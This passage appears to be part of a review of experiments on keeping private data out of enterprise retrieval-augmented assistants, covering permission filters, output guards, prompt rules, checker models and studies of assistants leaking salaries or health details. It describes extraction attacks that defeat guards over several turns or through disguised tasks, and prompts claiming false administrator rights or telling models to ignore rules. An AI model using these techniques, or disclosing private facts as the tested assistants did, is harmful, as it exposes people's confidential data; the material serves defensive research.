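The zeros are nearly guaranteed, because a working filter excludes what it is meant to exclude. Sibo Liu writes that exclusion "holds by construction" and that the experiment confirms it. The histories deliberately included distractors, so the 82% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use, but it does show how thoroughly a relevance search can ignore permissions. Forbidden facts took up an average of 2.7 of the five places in the contexts that contained any.

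The zeros are evidence that the code works only if the tests could have found a programming error. Sibo Liu deliberately broke an earlier version of the code in 71 ways, for example by reversing the comparison between people present and people allowed, or by skipping the check when the program looked up a fact directly. The tests caught all 71 errors, which is better evidence about the software than a long run of zeros.

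Without a permission check, the system put forbidden facts into 82% of its contexts, but they rarely reached the model's answers. The model answered with a fact about the wrong person in 7 of 9,984 judged answers, compared with none in the two designs that checked before ranking. The planned statistical test could not confirm a difference between numbers this small. The questions were also ordinary, and nobody was trying to extract the forbidden facts. An experimenter who examined only these answers would have found very little wrong with the system.

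### The 86.1% figure

Another result seems to contradict the post-filter's zero and to suggest that post-filtering fails most of the time. Liu and colleagues write in their survey that the common approach of retrieving first and filtering afterwards "still exposes unauthorized context in 86.1% of base queries". They cite *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026) by Rohith Namboothiri, and conclude from this and other results that a late check is far riskier than an early one.

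However, an appendix to the survey defines the number more narrowly, as the share of queries for which the system *retrieved* a chunk that the user was not authorised to read. This counts forbidden text that reached the search program, whether or not it reached the model. A flawless post-filter therefore scores badly, because it works by fetching forbidden chunks and discarding them. Sibo Liu's finding is compatible with this one because he measured the exact text passed to the model. His post-filter began with the same keyword ranking that put forbidden facts into the top five in 82% of unchecked contexts, so by Namboothiri's measure it would also have "exposed" forbidden text in most queries.

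The same appendix separately reports, for Namboothiri's paper, that forbidden keywords appeared in 41.3% and 29.5% of answers before authorisation moved to the front, and in none afterwards. Keyword matching can overcount, because a model may use the same word by coincidence, but rates this high suggest that the model did see forbidden text in some of the tests. Liu and colleagues do not record which design produced those answers. If the system retrieved first and filtered afterwards, either the filter let forbidden text through or it ran after the model had written its answer. The 86.1% figure can't show which of these happened, and it is not evidence that a working post-filter lets the model see forbidden text.

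In a review of authorisation in RAG, Namboothiri treats permission as a precondition for deciding which documents the search may consider. By that definition, post-filtering breaks the rule regardless of what reaches the model. This stricter standard has some practical basis, because between the search and the filter, forbidden chunks may pass into logs or caches, or to a reranker, a second model that sorts the candidates more carefully and that an outside company may run. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) adds that ranking sensitive content before the check lets the order of results reveal information, as Büttcher and Clarke found. It proposes that the system first resolve a query to document identifiers, then check permissions using only labels and relationships, and then fetch the contents of permitted documents. A post-filter could adopt part of this by holding back the text until the check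 is complete.

The case against a late permission check is that it leaves more places for something to go wrong. The experiments provide little evidence of how often this happens, which depends on software faults.

### Experiments that assume their result

*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) comes closest to testing where the permission check should sit. It compares splitting data between a vector store and a separate metadata store with keeping text, embeddings and permissions in a single PostgreSQL table. In 1,000 queries, the split design leaked documents between tenants 0.2% of the time, and the single table never did.

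That 0.2% is two queries, both from a simulation of faults in the application's filter. The rate therefore reflects how often the simulated filter failed, which Budigi and Sirigiri chose when they designed the test. It would be useful if they had based it on faults in real systems, but they don't explain how they chose it. The zero is also imprecise, because with no leaks in 1,000 queries, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence.

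Liu and colleagues also say that the single-table design leaves no filter for a programmer to forget, but the query they print checks permissions with two ordinary conditions, one matching the tenant and one matching rows that list the user as a permitted reader. Leaving out both would return every tenant's documents, and leaving out only the second would return documents within the tenant that the user may not read. Row-level security would prevent such mistakes because the database adds the conditions itself. They describe the experiment as a test of row-level security, but the printed query doesn't show it in use. Because each row lists its permitted users individually, somebody also has to expand nested groups in advance and update the rows when membership changes.

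Arceo and Narsing report that searches without a check leaked another tenant's data in 98 to 100% of probes, and that adding the check eliminated the leaks and added negligible time. Liu and colleagues report a drop from 80% to zero in the share of probes that returned at least one forbidden chunk. The high leak rate without a check confirms that similarity search does not separate tenants. The absence of leaks with the check follows from Arceo and Narsing's assumptions that the login system identifies each tenant correctly, every document carries the right owner, and the database applies its filters faithfully, which together rule out leaks through the search.

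*Privacy Conductor* tests its rules more directly, by running the permission decision for every pair of person and document. This can reveal a rule that gives the wrong answer, but because the test doesn't run the search, it can't reveal ways a search could bypass the rule.

### The cost in recall and speed

The recall figures in Sibo Liu's table are more informative than the zeros because they show that the check improved the assistant, when even a correct filter could easily have made it worse. On one question about a fact that changes over time, Sibo Liu varied the number of distractors from none to eight. Without a check, recall fell from 0.974 to 0.616 as facts about other people pushed the right ones out of the top five. With a check before ranking, recall stayed at 0.974, and the system fetched the same 20 candidates each time. An account manager's assistant looking for the handbook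 might benefit in the same way if a check removed 400 salary rows before ranking.

Separate memories did much worse, at 0.740. If Bob hears a fact in a group conversation, he is entitled to have the assistant recall it when they talk alone, but an assistant with a separate memory for each conversation can't find it. Similarly, a firm may have a document in its Sales index that somebody in HR is also allowed to read. The firm could copy the document into the HR index, but Sibo Liu's version did not make such copies, so the result shows the loss from strict separation without them.

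The post-filter's perfect tie with the early checks is less reassuring because eight distractors could never fill its window of 20 candidates, so enough permitted facts always survived. The test did not come close to the case where a user may read only 5% of the collection, and the arithmetic for that case still applies. In a further comparison on 2,549 questions from conversations that other researchers had written, all six designs had the same recall. Those collections don't record who was entitled to see what, so the designs had little chance to differ.

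Early checks can also reduce recall in large collections of embeddings. Comparing a question with millions of chunks takes too long, so many systems use an approximate method called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). It links each chunk to some of its nearest neighbours, and the search follows the links towards the question. If 95% of the chunks are forbidden, a search that doesn't cross them can stop before it reaches the best permitted chunk. A search that crosses them and discards them afterwards is post-filtering inside the database. Sibo Liu cites research on this trade-off, but the experiment avoids it because it uses keyword ranking and small histories. When a user may read only a few thousand chunks, a system can also avoid it by comparing the question with each permitted chunk instead of following links.

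Budigi and Sirigiri measured search speed in two layouts of one PostgreSQL database. One layout used a single table, and the "split" design used separate tables to stand in for separate products. The tests used 50,000 documents, 20 tenants and an HNSW index. A search by similarity alone took about 0.9 milliseconds in both designs. With conditions on tenant and category, the split design took 1.77 milliseconds and the single table took 0.46. With a condition on date, the times were 9.63 and 0.75 milliseconds, respectively.

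They don't report recall, and a search can be fast because it returns too little. They used a version of pgvector, the extension that adds embeddings to PostgreSQL, that applies conditions only after HNSW has returned its candidates (40 by default). If the tenants were equal in size, each could read 5% of the documents, so on average only two candidates would pass the filter when the query asks for five. PostgreSQL may have avoided this by using a different index for those queries, but there is no way to tell without recall figures. Arceo and Narsing, who recommend pgvector among other databases, say that filtering during the search keeps recall perfect at any size, which is true of an exact search but not guaranteed for an approximate one.

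At any level of recall, these delays are tiny compared with the seconds a language model may take to write an answer. Büttcher and Clarke's early check was also sometimes faster than checking at the end. Speed is therefore a poor reason to leave the check until last, but convenience is a better one, especially when the permissions are stored in a service outside the search engine and change often.

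### When the check has the wrong information

The systems in the experiments above had a correct record of who could read what, but Liu and colleagues also describe studies in which the system did not. One system, ARBITER, used a language model to work out which documents suited a user's role. It was right on 85% of 389 queries and scored 0.89 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrongly admitted and wrongly blocked documents. A simple fixed filter had an F1 score of 0.93 to 0.94. In another study, a defence for a system that combines embeddings with a graph of linked documents became vulnerable when researchers randomly corrupted 5 to 10% of the metadata labels.

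In a third study in the survey, the system chose the right collection to search only 63 to 75% of the time, but it never returned anything unauthorised in 200 queries. A separate rule decided permission, so the system could choose the wrong collection without leaking anything. ARBITER, by contrast, used a model to decide permission, so the model's errors became access errors.

Text that the assistant produces also needs permissions. If it stores a summary of one HR file and one Sales file, the summary has no original ACL to copy. Sibo Liu's rule is to admit only people who may read all the sources. In eight test cases, this rule kept every summary or other derived item available to somebody, whereas a rule that suppressed all such items kept none available. When the system can't establish where an item came from, it doesn't store the item or keeps it out of use, and when it can't identify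 everyone in a conversation, it uses only public facts. Both choices fail closed, and Sibo Liu found that failing closed on uncertain identities removed exposure but reduced recall somewhat. Neither helps when the system confidently mistakes one user for another, because the check then works as designed but gives that user the other person's documents.

Finally, the permission check must cover every route to the text. Sibo Liu cites a shared memory service whose developers found that requesting an item by its identifier could bypass the restriction on ordinary searches. Arceo and Narsing point to a similar gap when the user's device runs the assistant's searches and model calls, because someone who alters that program can skip the check. They therefore run all these steps on the server, which adds some delay for tools that could have run on the device.

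## Experiments on asking a model or filter to withhold what was retrieved

A permission check lets a salary row through if the access control list (ACL) is wrong, or if the reader is entitled to see the file but should not pass its contents on. To protect the data, a firm can then act only on the question, the model or the answer.

The easiest way to make a model withhold retrieved text is to instruct it. The developer adds a line to the prompt, such as "The user is an account manager. Do not reveal other people's pay", and the model has to apply it to every question. A second model can check the draft answer against the rules and approve or block it. The developer can also fine-tune the model on thousands of examples that pair a role and a question with either an answer or a refusal, so that refusing no longer depends on a line in the prompt. A query classifier reads only the question and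 can stop it before the search begins. An output filter compares the finished answer with the protected text and deletes whatever matches.

### Copied words and recovered facts

Liu and colleagues' survey includes the closest thing to a direct comparison, a test of several of these controls and a permission filter on the same documents. The testbed held 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers. For each document, people wrote three questions about its facts and hid them from the attacker. The attacker was a program that could make three requests to the assistant, adapting each to the answers, refusals and deletions it had received so far. The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025.

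The results concern documents that the user should not receive word for word. Some were closed to the user. The user could ask about the others but not receive quotations from them, as with a market report that a firm's licence allows staff to consult but not copy. The permission filter removed the closed documents before the model received them. The output guard deleted any run of eight words in the answer that matched a protected document, after undoing simple disguises such as extra characters between words. The table gives the results for 40 documents and 120 facts.

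| Controls | Documents with copied text | Facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 of 40 | 72 of 120 (60.0%) |
| Output guard | 0 of 40 | 58 of 120 (48.3%) |
| Output guard, instruction to summarise | 0 of 40 | 47 of 120 (39.2%) |
| Output guard, permission filter | 0 of 40 | 27 of 120 (22.5%) |
| All three | 0 of 40 | 33 of 120 (27.5%) |

The guard cut copying to zero, as designed, but it made much less difference to the facts. With so few documents, the drop from 72 to 58 could be chance. Such a guard would not help Priya in the pay file, because "Priya is going up 4% from £48,200" has only seven words and the guard looks for matching runs of eight.

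With the guard in place, the attacker had recovered 3.3% of the facts after one request, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after three, so a test with a single question would have found almost no leakage. But Liu and colleagues don't report what the attacker recovered after one request without the guard, so the low starting figure may be due more to a weak opening question than to the guard. Another of their tests supports this explanation. In response to a single request for a detailed paraphrase, Qwen3-8B leaked 14.6% of the facts without the guard and 12.4% with it. A larger model, Phi-4-14B, leaked 46.0% without it and 38.4% with it.

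The guard did better when people judged the answers. Two annotators, who did not know which controls were on, rated how much of the source a sample of answers revealed. With the guard on, the number of answers that revealed a substantial part fell from 6 of 18 to none for Qwen3-8B, and from 12 of 18 to 7 for Phi-4-14B. So the guard can withhold some content as well as wording, though how much depends on the model and on what the user asks.

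Adding the permission filter had a larger effect, cutting the recovered facts from 58 to 27. With correct labels, no closed document could reach the model, so those 27 facts came from documents the user was allowed to ask about, from other permitted passages that mention the same facts, or from the model's training. Training is a plausible source because models train on Wikipedia. With the guard alone, the attacker recovered 62.7% of the Wikipedia facts but only 24.4% of those from scientific papers. In a longer test, Liu and colleagues ran the same attacks with and without the target document in the context. Including it raised recovery on Qwen3-8B by 43 percentage points, so much of the leakage did come from the retrieved text.

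However, the permission filter doesn't stop a model from quoting a document that the reader is entitled to retrieve. In a further test with the filter alone, four small models still copied text from 30 to 47% of the documents they were not supposed to quote, because the filter correctly let users retrieve some of those documents. Adding the guard brought that to zero. A publisher who licenses a database to subscribers needs the guard, while the HR officer, who wants to keep a figure from Tom, needs the filter.

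The guard deleted something from 7 to 17% of answers to ordinary questions but barely changed their quality scores. When the attacker asked for a document in pieces over four turns, a guard that checked each answer separately no longer stopped every copy. It let through 3 to 8% of those that would otherwise have succeeded. A version that checked the whole conversation stopped them all.

### What happens when labels are missing

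The permission filter depends on each document carrying a correct access label. To test this, Liu and colleagues left out 12.5% of the labels. When the filter treated unlabelled documents as open to everyone (fail-open), 12.5% of the forbidden documents reached the models, and the four models copied text from between 9.4% and 12.5% of all forbidden documents. With every label in place, they had copied from none.

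The leak rate almost equalled the share of missing labels because nothing else in that set-up would have caught a document that the filter let through, and the models copied most of what they received. The researchers chose the 12.5% figure, so it does not measure how many labels a real firm is missing. Field studies of labelling would have to measure that.

Treating unlabelled documents as forbidden (fail-closed) brought the copying back to zero. It also lowered the quality score for ordinary answers by about 0.02 (the models scored between 0.25 and 0.37), because the filter now withheld harmless documents that lacked a label. That trade-off looks worthwhile at this level of missing labels, but it would not be in a firm where most files are unlabelled, since the assistant would have little left to search. Failing closed also doesn't catch wrong labels. When Liu and colleagues changed labels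 instead of removing them, 12.5% of the forbidden documents got through again.

### Instructions in the prompt

Liu and colleagues tested two instructions from an existing benchmark. One told the model to summarise the relevant material in its own words, and the other forbade it to expose raw database content or facts available only from the database. An attacker then made up to seven requests. On Qwen3-8B, the presence of the target document raised fact recovery by 43.3 percentage points with no instruction, 42.5 with the instruction to summarise and 45.8 with the prohibition. The instruction to summarise reduced copying by 36 points and the prohibition reduced it by 12.5, but the model gave away the same facts in different words. A narrower measure, limited to facts that take at least four words to state, fell by about 16 points with the instruction to summarise.

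A more specific instruction can work much better. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used medical and administrative records from a hospital system with four roles, including doctors and accountants, and four permission levels for each role. The level determines which fields of a record a user may see. The researchers put a record into the context, asked about it, and counted the answers that revealed a forbidden field. With no rule in the prompt, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, revealed a forbidden field 97% of the time. When the prompt spelled out the rule, the rate fell to 9.0% for Llama but only to 42.2% for Qwen.

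The two models are of similar size and age and received the same rules, but one leaked nearly five times as often as the other. A firm therefore can't assume that an instruction will work as well after it switches models. When the users' prompts also falsely claimed administrator rights or told the model to ignore its rules, Llama's leak rate rose to 14.0%.

### A second model as checker, and trained refusals

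Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, compared instructions, checkers and fine-tuning on one task, in which a model turns questions about databases into queries in SQL, the usual language for searching them. The questions came from two standard collections, Spider and BIRD. They gave each database four roles: one could read everything, one only some of the tables, one only certain columns of every table, and one very little. The model had to write the query if the role allowed it and refuse if not.

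In the simplest design, a single prompt contained the role, its permissions and the question. In the checker design, one model wrote the query without seeing the permissions, and a second model checked the query against them. The third design used models fine-tuned on Spider examples. The scores below are F1 for refusals, so they reflect both wrongful refusals and failures to refuse. The prompt and checker scores are for models given no worked examples.

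| Design and model | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | 0.701 |
| Checker, GPT-4o-mini | 0.877 | 0.852 |
| Single prompt, Mistral-7B | 0.599 | 0.552 |
| Checker, Mistral-7B | 0.874 | 0.816 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.933 | 0.663 |

Separating permission checks from query writing helped every model, especially the weaker one. It also made the assistant more useful. GPT-4o-mini wrote a working query for 68% of the permitted Spider questions when it didn't also have to judge permissions, compared with 42% when it did. The checkers still made many mistakes. GPT-4o-mini's checker let through 14% of the forbidden requests on Spider and 5% on BIRD, where more than a fifth of its refusals were wrong.

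Fine-tuning gave the best result on Spider and one of the worst on BIRD, whose databases the model had not trained on. The model had apparently learned more about the training databases than about how to apply a permission rule in general.

Klisura and colleagues sorted the BIRD policies by length and found that every design did worse on the longer ones. The checker's score fell from 0.90 on short policies to 0.69 on long ones, the single prompt's from 0.81 to 0.63, and the fine-tuned model's from 0.77 to 0.55. This is discouraging for a firm whose permissions have built up over years and would take many pages to write out.

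Klisura and colleagues chose databases because right and wrong decisions are so clear there. To mark the models' results, they used an ordinary program that determined the right decision for each question by comparing the tables and columns a query needs with the ones the role may read. A database can run the same comparison on any query a model writes, and long policies don't make it less accurate. So for structured data, existing software can perform without error a check on which the models made mistakes. The researchers conclude that a model's own sense of permissions should work together with an external check.

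The boundaries are less clear in ordinary documents, and trained refusals do no better. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) invented two companies with 20 roles each and fine-tuned six small language models to answer or refuse a request according to the sender's role. On requests adapted from a public collection, the models answered 24 to 34% of those they should have refused, and refused 17 to 23% of those they should have answered. Models trained only to say yes or no did somewhat better. The best, a small classifier of an older type, wrongly allowed 18% of the unauthorised requests. The test was hard because the researchers had assigned requests to roles by grouping similar texts, with no written rule defining each role's scope.

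### Judging the question

A classifier that reads only the question has even less information to judge by. *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise* (Byun, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for engineers in the Korean car industry. It decided whether a question was safe to send to another company's language model, so it protected what the question itself might reveal. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and tested it on 103 harmless questions and 191 sensitive ones, 101 of which named a secret project.

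The classifier caught 100 of the 101 questions with a project name. Its recall over all 191 was 74.35%, which means that it caught 142 in total and therefore only 42 of the 90 without a name. (Liu and colleagues' survey gives 74.35% as the recall for questions that omit the name, which makes the classifier look better on them than it was.)

A human expert who judged the same questions caught 146 of the 191 sensitive ones (76.44%) and raised more false alarms than the classifier did. A better classifier may therefore not help much. For example, "Why is it necessary to change the location of the door pushing bracket?" might concern a car already on sale or one that nobody outside the company has seen, and a reader can't tell which from the question alone. The expert, an experienced engineer, also disagreed with the answer key on about a quarter of the sensitive questions, so some of its labels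 may be matters of opinion.

*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to compare both the user's question and the system's answer with a written description of the user's role. This design came second in the earlier comparison with a fixed filter. That comparison used 603 descriptions of spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, each tagged with the types of character allowed to cast the spell, and the fixed filter only matched the tags.

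Based on the published precision and recall, ARBITER with its best model, Qwen2.5-14B, let through about 24 of the 261 questions that should have been blocked, while the fixed filter let through about 5. Both wrongly blocked more than 30 of the 128 permitted questions, so the fixed filter's advantage was almost entirely in leaks, which matter most here. Some of the fixed filter's leaks didn't disclose a document, because the model already knew the rules of the game and answered from memory.

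How well each half of ARBITER worked depended heavily on the model. Used alone, the check on answers caught 87% of violations with Qwen2.5-14B and 44% with DeepSeek-R1, while the check on questions caught 60% with Qwen and 85% with DeepSeek. Lorenzo and colleagues value the design because a firm can change a role by rewriting a sentence, without retagging its documents. That could matter to an organisation whose files have no tags. They don't claim the design is more accurate than the fixed filter. It needs several extra model calls for each question, and they did not measure the delay.

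These tests mostly involved people asking ordinary questions. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied users who try to extract as much of the index as they can. They allowed each attacker 200 questions and measured how much was extracted as a share of the theoretical maximum, in which every question yields only new passages. On a collection of financial questions with DeepSeek-V3, six published methods extracted between 7 and 58% of that maximum without a defence. A detector that used GPT-4.1-mini to judge the intention behind each question cut all of them to 2% or less.

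The detector caught the published attacks because they openly ask for text to be repeated. When Zhang and colleagues disguised the same aim as a harmless task, the attacks extracted between 11 and 60% with the detector still running. Adding an output filter that blocked answers overlapping heavily with the retrieved text lowered this to between 3 and 30%, but 30% of a large index is still a great deal of text. The test covered one model and one collection.

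### The case for control during generation

Supporters of generation-time control don't usually deny this, but they argue that a rule about documents is too coarse. For example, a team leader may be allowed to see the proposed pay rises for her staff but not their current salaries, even though both figures are in the same row. She can't do her job if the system withholds the row, but if the system retrieves it, something has to keep the salaries out of the answer. Sun and colleagues write that access control limits what the model can reach but leaves its use of the text "largely unconstrained". Lorenzo and colleagues also consider filtering at retrieval insufficient where access rules are strict.

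Sun and colleagues propose acting on a model's hidden state, *h*, instead of its prompt. The hidden state is the long list of numbers that each layer uses to represent the text so far. They recorded *h* for the same question with and without a description of the user's permissions, and took the difference. Across many questions, the differences lay mostly along a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose hidden state has 3,584 numbers, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation.

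Their method learns a matrix *R* that extracts such a small set of directions, and for each permission level *k* a correction made up of a matrix *W* and a list of numbers *b*. While the model is writing an answer, the system computes

*z* = *R* *h*

*h*′ = *h* + α *R*ᵀ(*W*ₖ*z* + *b*ₖ − *z*)

and continues with *h*′ in place of *h*. The term in brackets is the change that the correction makes within the small set of directions, and *R*ᵀ converts it back to the full length. The factor α sets the strength. The researchers found that about 0.5 worked best, because a weaker correction left leaks and a stronger one also suppressed permitted information. The rest of the model stays as it was.

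On the hospital records, this cut the share of answers that revealed a forbidden field to 0.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 9.0% and 42.2% for a rule in the prompt. Llama's answers kept nearly all of their permitted content, and Qwen's kept far more of it than under the prompt rule. When users claimed rights they did not have, 1.0% of Llama's answers revealed a forbidden field.

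These are the best results for any generation-time control described here, and they counter the complaint that such controls must either leak or refuse too much. But the researchers tested two small models on one collection of records, and trained the corrections on examples from that same collection. The fine-tuned model in Klisura and colleagues' experiment also did very well on familiar data. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and say their method strengthens existing access control "rather than replacing it".

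The method needs the user's permission level as an input, so it can't correct a mistaken one. It also needs training for every level, whereas changing an ACL takes a moment.

The argument about coarse rules is much stronger for running text than for text divided into fields, such as a spreadsheet or a medical form. A firm can store each field as its own chunk with its own ACL. One role in Klisura and colleagues' experiment could read only certain columns, and a database enforces that kind of restriction without any model. But a page of meeting notes may contain one sentence about a colleague's illness among twenty about a product launch, and no field separates them. The firm could have somebody remove the sentence before indexing the notes, or withhold the whole page. If neither is acceptable, it has to rely on the model.

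### The same choice in training data

Developers face a similar choice when they train a model. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or include it and teach the model to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches for knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data with the relevant texts filtered out. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on the subject.

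The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this further training, on 300 million tokens of text. That was more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. This supports the idea that leaving information out protects it better than telling a model to withhold it. But resistance to retraining doesn't help against Tom, because he can't retrain the firm's assistant.

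The filtered models could still use the dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the context, for example through a search tool. A RAG system adds retrieved text to the context for every question, so a firm that wants to protect the pay file by omission has to keep it out of the search results.

### Who tests the defences

Of the 118 studies of RAG defences that Liu and colleagues examined, 108 (92%) reported that their defence improved protection, nine reported mixed results and one reported that it made protection worse. The studies cover every kind of defence, including those against planted false documents, so the 92% figure isn't a success rate for stopping leaks.

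The way researchers run these tests helps explain the figure. Most test their own defence against attacks they set up themselves. Liu and colleagues recorded some concern about the independence of the evaluation in 109 studies and low concern in only one. In 51 studies the attacker could ask a single question, and in 25 the attacker didn't question the system at all. Only 11 let the attacker ask several questions and learn from the answers, the condition under which the output guard's leakage rose from 3.3% to 48.3%. The most popular test collections are encyclopedia articles and web pages, which contain few secrets. Only 16 studies considered a user who is allowed to query the documents, the case where a filter on answers is most clearly useful.

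Studies that examined what users received also found leaks more often. An adaptive attacker recovered some protected content in three of the eight studies that measured copied text and two of the six that measured personal identifiers, compared with one of the 26 that measured whether the system blocked access. These numbers are small, and a study that counts only blocked documents is less likely to detect a leak in an answer.

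Liu and colleagues' testbed has a related weakness. They built both the output guard and the attacker that defeated it, and the defeat supports their thesis that stopping copying doesn't prove protection. This objection applies less to their permission-filter results, because a model can't copy a forbidden document from its context if the document never reaches it, whoever runs the test.

The models' age is another reason for caution. Most of the experiments used small models from 2023 to 2025, such as Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini, which newer models have long since surpassed. The most recent models were GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, both released at the end of 2025. Zhang and colleagues tested these two without a filter, and their most successful attack on an index of Enron emails extracted 83% of the theoretical maximum from a system using GPT-5.1 and 88% from one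 using Gemini 3 Flash.

Stronger models might well be better at applying permission rules. In Klisura and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini's checker scored 0.877 when it reasoned step by step before deciding and 0.798 when it did not, and recent models reason far better. But a model that follows the developer's instructions more closely may also follow the user's more closely. Zhang and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a standard test of instruction-following tended to leak more (a correlation of 0.58, which would account for about a third of the variation between models). A firm would have to test its own assistant, with several questions in a row, to find out which tendency prevails in current models, and test again whenever it changes the model.

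## Experiments on leaks that correct permissions do not stop

Suppose the firm now has the permissions right. Only the HR officer and the four directors can read the pay file, the index enforces this, and the assistant never gives its model a document that the user is not allowed to read. Priya's salary can still reach the wrong person. When a director uses the assistant, it may put the salary in an email or post it in a channel that Tom reads. Tom may work it out from documents he can read. An outsider may send the firm a document that tricks the assistant into revealing it.

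### When the assistant passes on what its user may read

A director asks the assistant to brief a recruitment agency on a vacancy in Priya's team. The assistant searches the director's files and writes that the firm wants an account manager with five years' experience, and that its last recruit, Priya, earns £48,200. The director has permission to read that figure, which came from a confidential pay review, and the agency needs some idea of the pay. But Priya would not expect her salary to be shared with an outside firm.

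The message violates contextual integrity, the principle that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in a 2004 article. A doctor may send a patient's test results to another doctor, but not to a loan officer at the patient's bank. Researchers who use this principle describe each flow by the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the conditions under which it is shared. An ACL governs only the flow from the file store to the director, and the leak happens in the next flow.

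*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a test of office assistants. In each of 125 invented scenarios, an employee asks the assistant to gather material from simulated email, chats, calendars and meeting notes and send someone a message. The material contains four facts that the message needs and four that the recipient should not get, such as the lowest price a negotiator would accept. The researchers counted a violation if the message revealed any of those four.

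The nine models, all from 2024 and 2025, had violation rates ranging from 15.80% of scenarios (DeepSeek-R1) to 50.87% (Grok-3). DeepSeek-R1's rate was low partly because it shared less information, conveying only 53% of the facts needed in its messages. GPT-5 conveyed 93% of them and committed violations in 27.83% of scenarios.

The direction of the message made a large difference. The table averages the published rates over the nine models.

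| Message goes to | Scenarios with a violation | Needed facts conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| A superior | 40% | 88% |
| A peer | 36% | 85% |
| Another part of the organisation | 30% | 82% |
| Somebody outside the company | 23% | 89% |
| A subordinate | 21% | 87% |

Messages to superiors leaked almost twice as often as messages to subordinates, although both conveyed about the same share of the needed facts. Fu and colleagues suggest that models roughly distinguish recipients by rank and by whether they work for the company, and are more careful with some than others. But each direction had only 25 scenarios, so the scenarios' topics may explain part of the difference.

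When the user did something as ordinary as listing the sources to consult, GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled and it conveyed fewer of the needed facts. Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information lowered its violation rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but also lowered the share of needed facts it conveyed from 93% to 81%. More reasoning helped only slightly, and the larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than the smaller ones.

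Testing a single message may understate how much a model would leak in a longer conversation. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) paired small open models in conversations, such as one between a tenant's assistant and a landlord. Each model acted for an invented person about whom it held some 147 facts. With no privacy instruction, the share of facts that Qwen3-4B-Thinking revealed inappropriately was about three times as high over six turns as over one. (The paper gives the shares as 1.6% and 4.9% in its main text and ten times higher in an appendix, so only the ratio is safe to use.) The share rose 1.4-fold for Llama-3.1-8B and did not rise for Qwen3-8B-Thinking. A privacy instruction cut the worst model's six-turn leakage by 43% but did not help Llama. Across the seven models tested, those that shared more of what the task required generally also leaked more.

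Newer models still collect facts they should leave out. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) gave models every fact about a workplace team and a strict privacy instruction, then asked them to note what they needed for a decision, such as who should take on a piece of work. Each model attempted 265 scenarios three times. Of the facts that should have been left out, 19.3% appeared at least once in GPT-6 Astra's notes and 40.3% in Claude Fable 5.1's. The models made these notes before deciding, so a recipient of the final answer might see less.

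GPT-5.6 Sol almost never included personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2%). But it wrongly included 35.7% of private details attached to a fact it needed, such as the medical appointment that explains why a colleague is busy from 10 to 11. It also included 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. Removing unrelated documents from the corpus would therefore mostly remove facts the model already leaves out.

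Limiting retrieval to documents that the recipient may read would stop these leaks, but it would also keep the assistant from drafting many useful messages, because people often write to share information the recipient doesn't have. A firm could keep the pay file out of an assistant that only drafts external email. But if the salary range and Priya's salary are in the same document, either someone has to separate them before indexing or the model has to separate them while writing.

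Checking the model's output helps. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, a published method called PrivacyChecker filtered what the model had gathered and cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of inappropriate facts from 24.8% to about 6%. The share of needed facts that remained also fell, from 97% to 78%. That loss might be acceptable in a draft that a director will complete, but less so for an assistant that sends messages unattended.

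### When a whole channel reads the answer

In a shared channel, the person who asks a question and the people who read the answer may have different permissions. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) retells a scenario from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. A chief financial officer adds an assistant to a Slack channel, where it runs with the officer's permissions. A junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget. The assistant consults executive salary schedules, which the officer is allowed to read, and posts an answer that reveals the chief executive's pay to the whole channel.

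The scenario is hypothetical, and Kolhe works for Okta, which sells software for managing identities and permissions. But the remedy is sound. The assistant should retrieve only what everyone in the channel is allowed to read, which is the intersection rule Bhatt and colleagues proposed for Alice's email.

There may be few documents that every member of a channel is allowed to read. Suppose a channel has 20 members and each may read 90% of the firm's documents. If their permissions were independent, only 12% of the documents (0.9²⁰) would be open to all 20. Real colleagues' permissions overlap much more than this, but one contractor can still shrink the shared set to almost nothing. Somebody who joins next month can also often scroll back to today's answer, so the assistant would have to account for future readers as well.

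Without such a rule, the model has to keep track of the audience itself. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 562 invented group chats among coworkers. The assistant spoke for one employee and had notes of that person's private conversations, which included details such as health and immigration status. Each chat ended with a reasonable work question, and a careless answer could disclose private information.

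To isolate the effect of the group, the researchers compared answers that one colleague would see with answers that the whole group would see. In both versions, they told the model who should not receive the private information. GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14.2% of the one-to-one cases and 26.7% of the group cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 9.9% to 23.5%. Five small open models leaked in 57 to 70% of the group cases. The group made no difference for one of them, which already leaked in 62.5% of the one-to-one cases.

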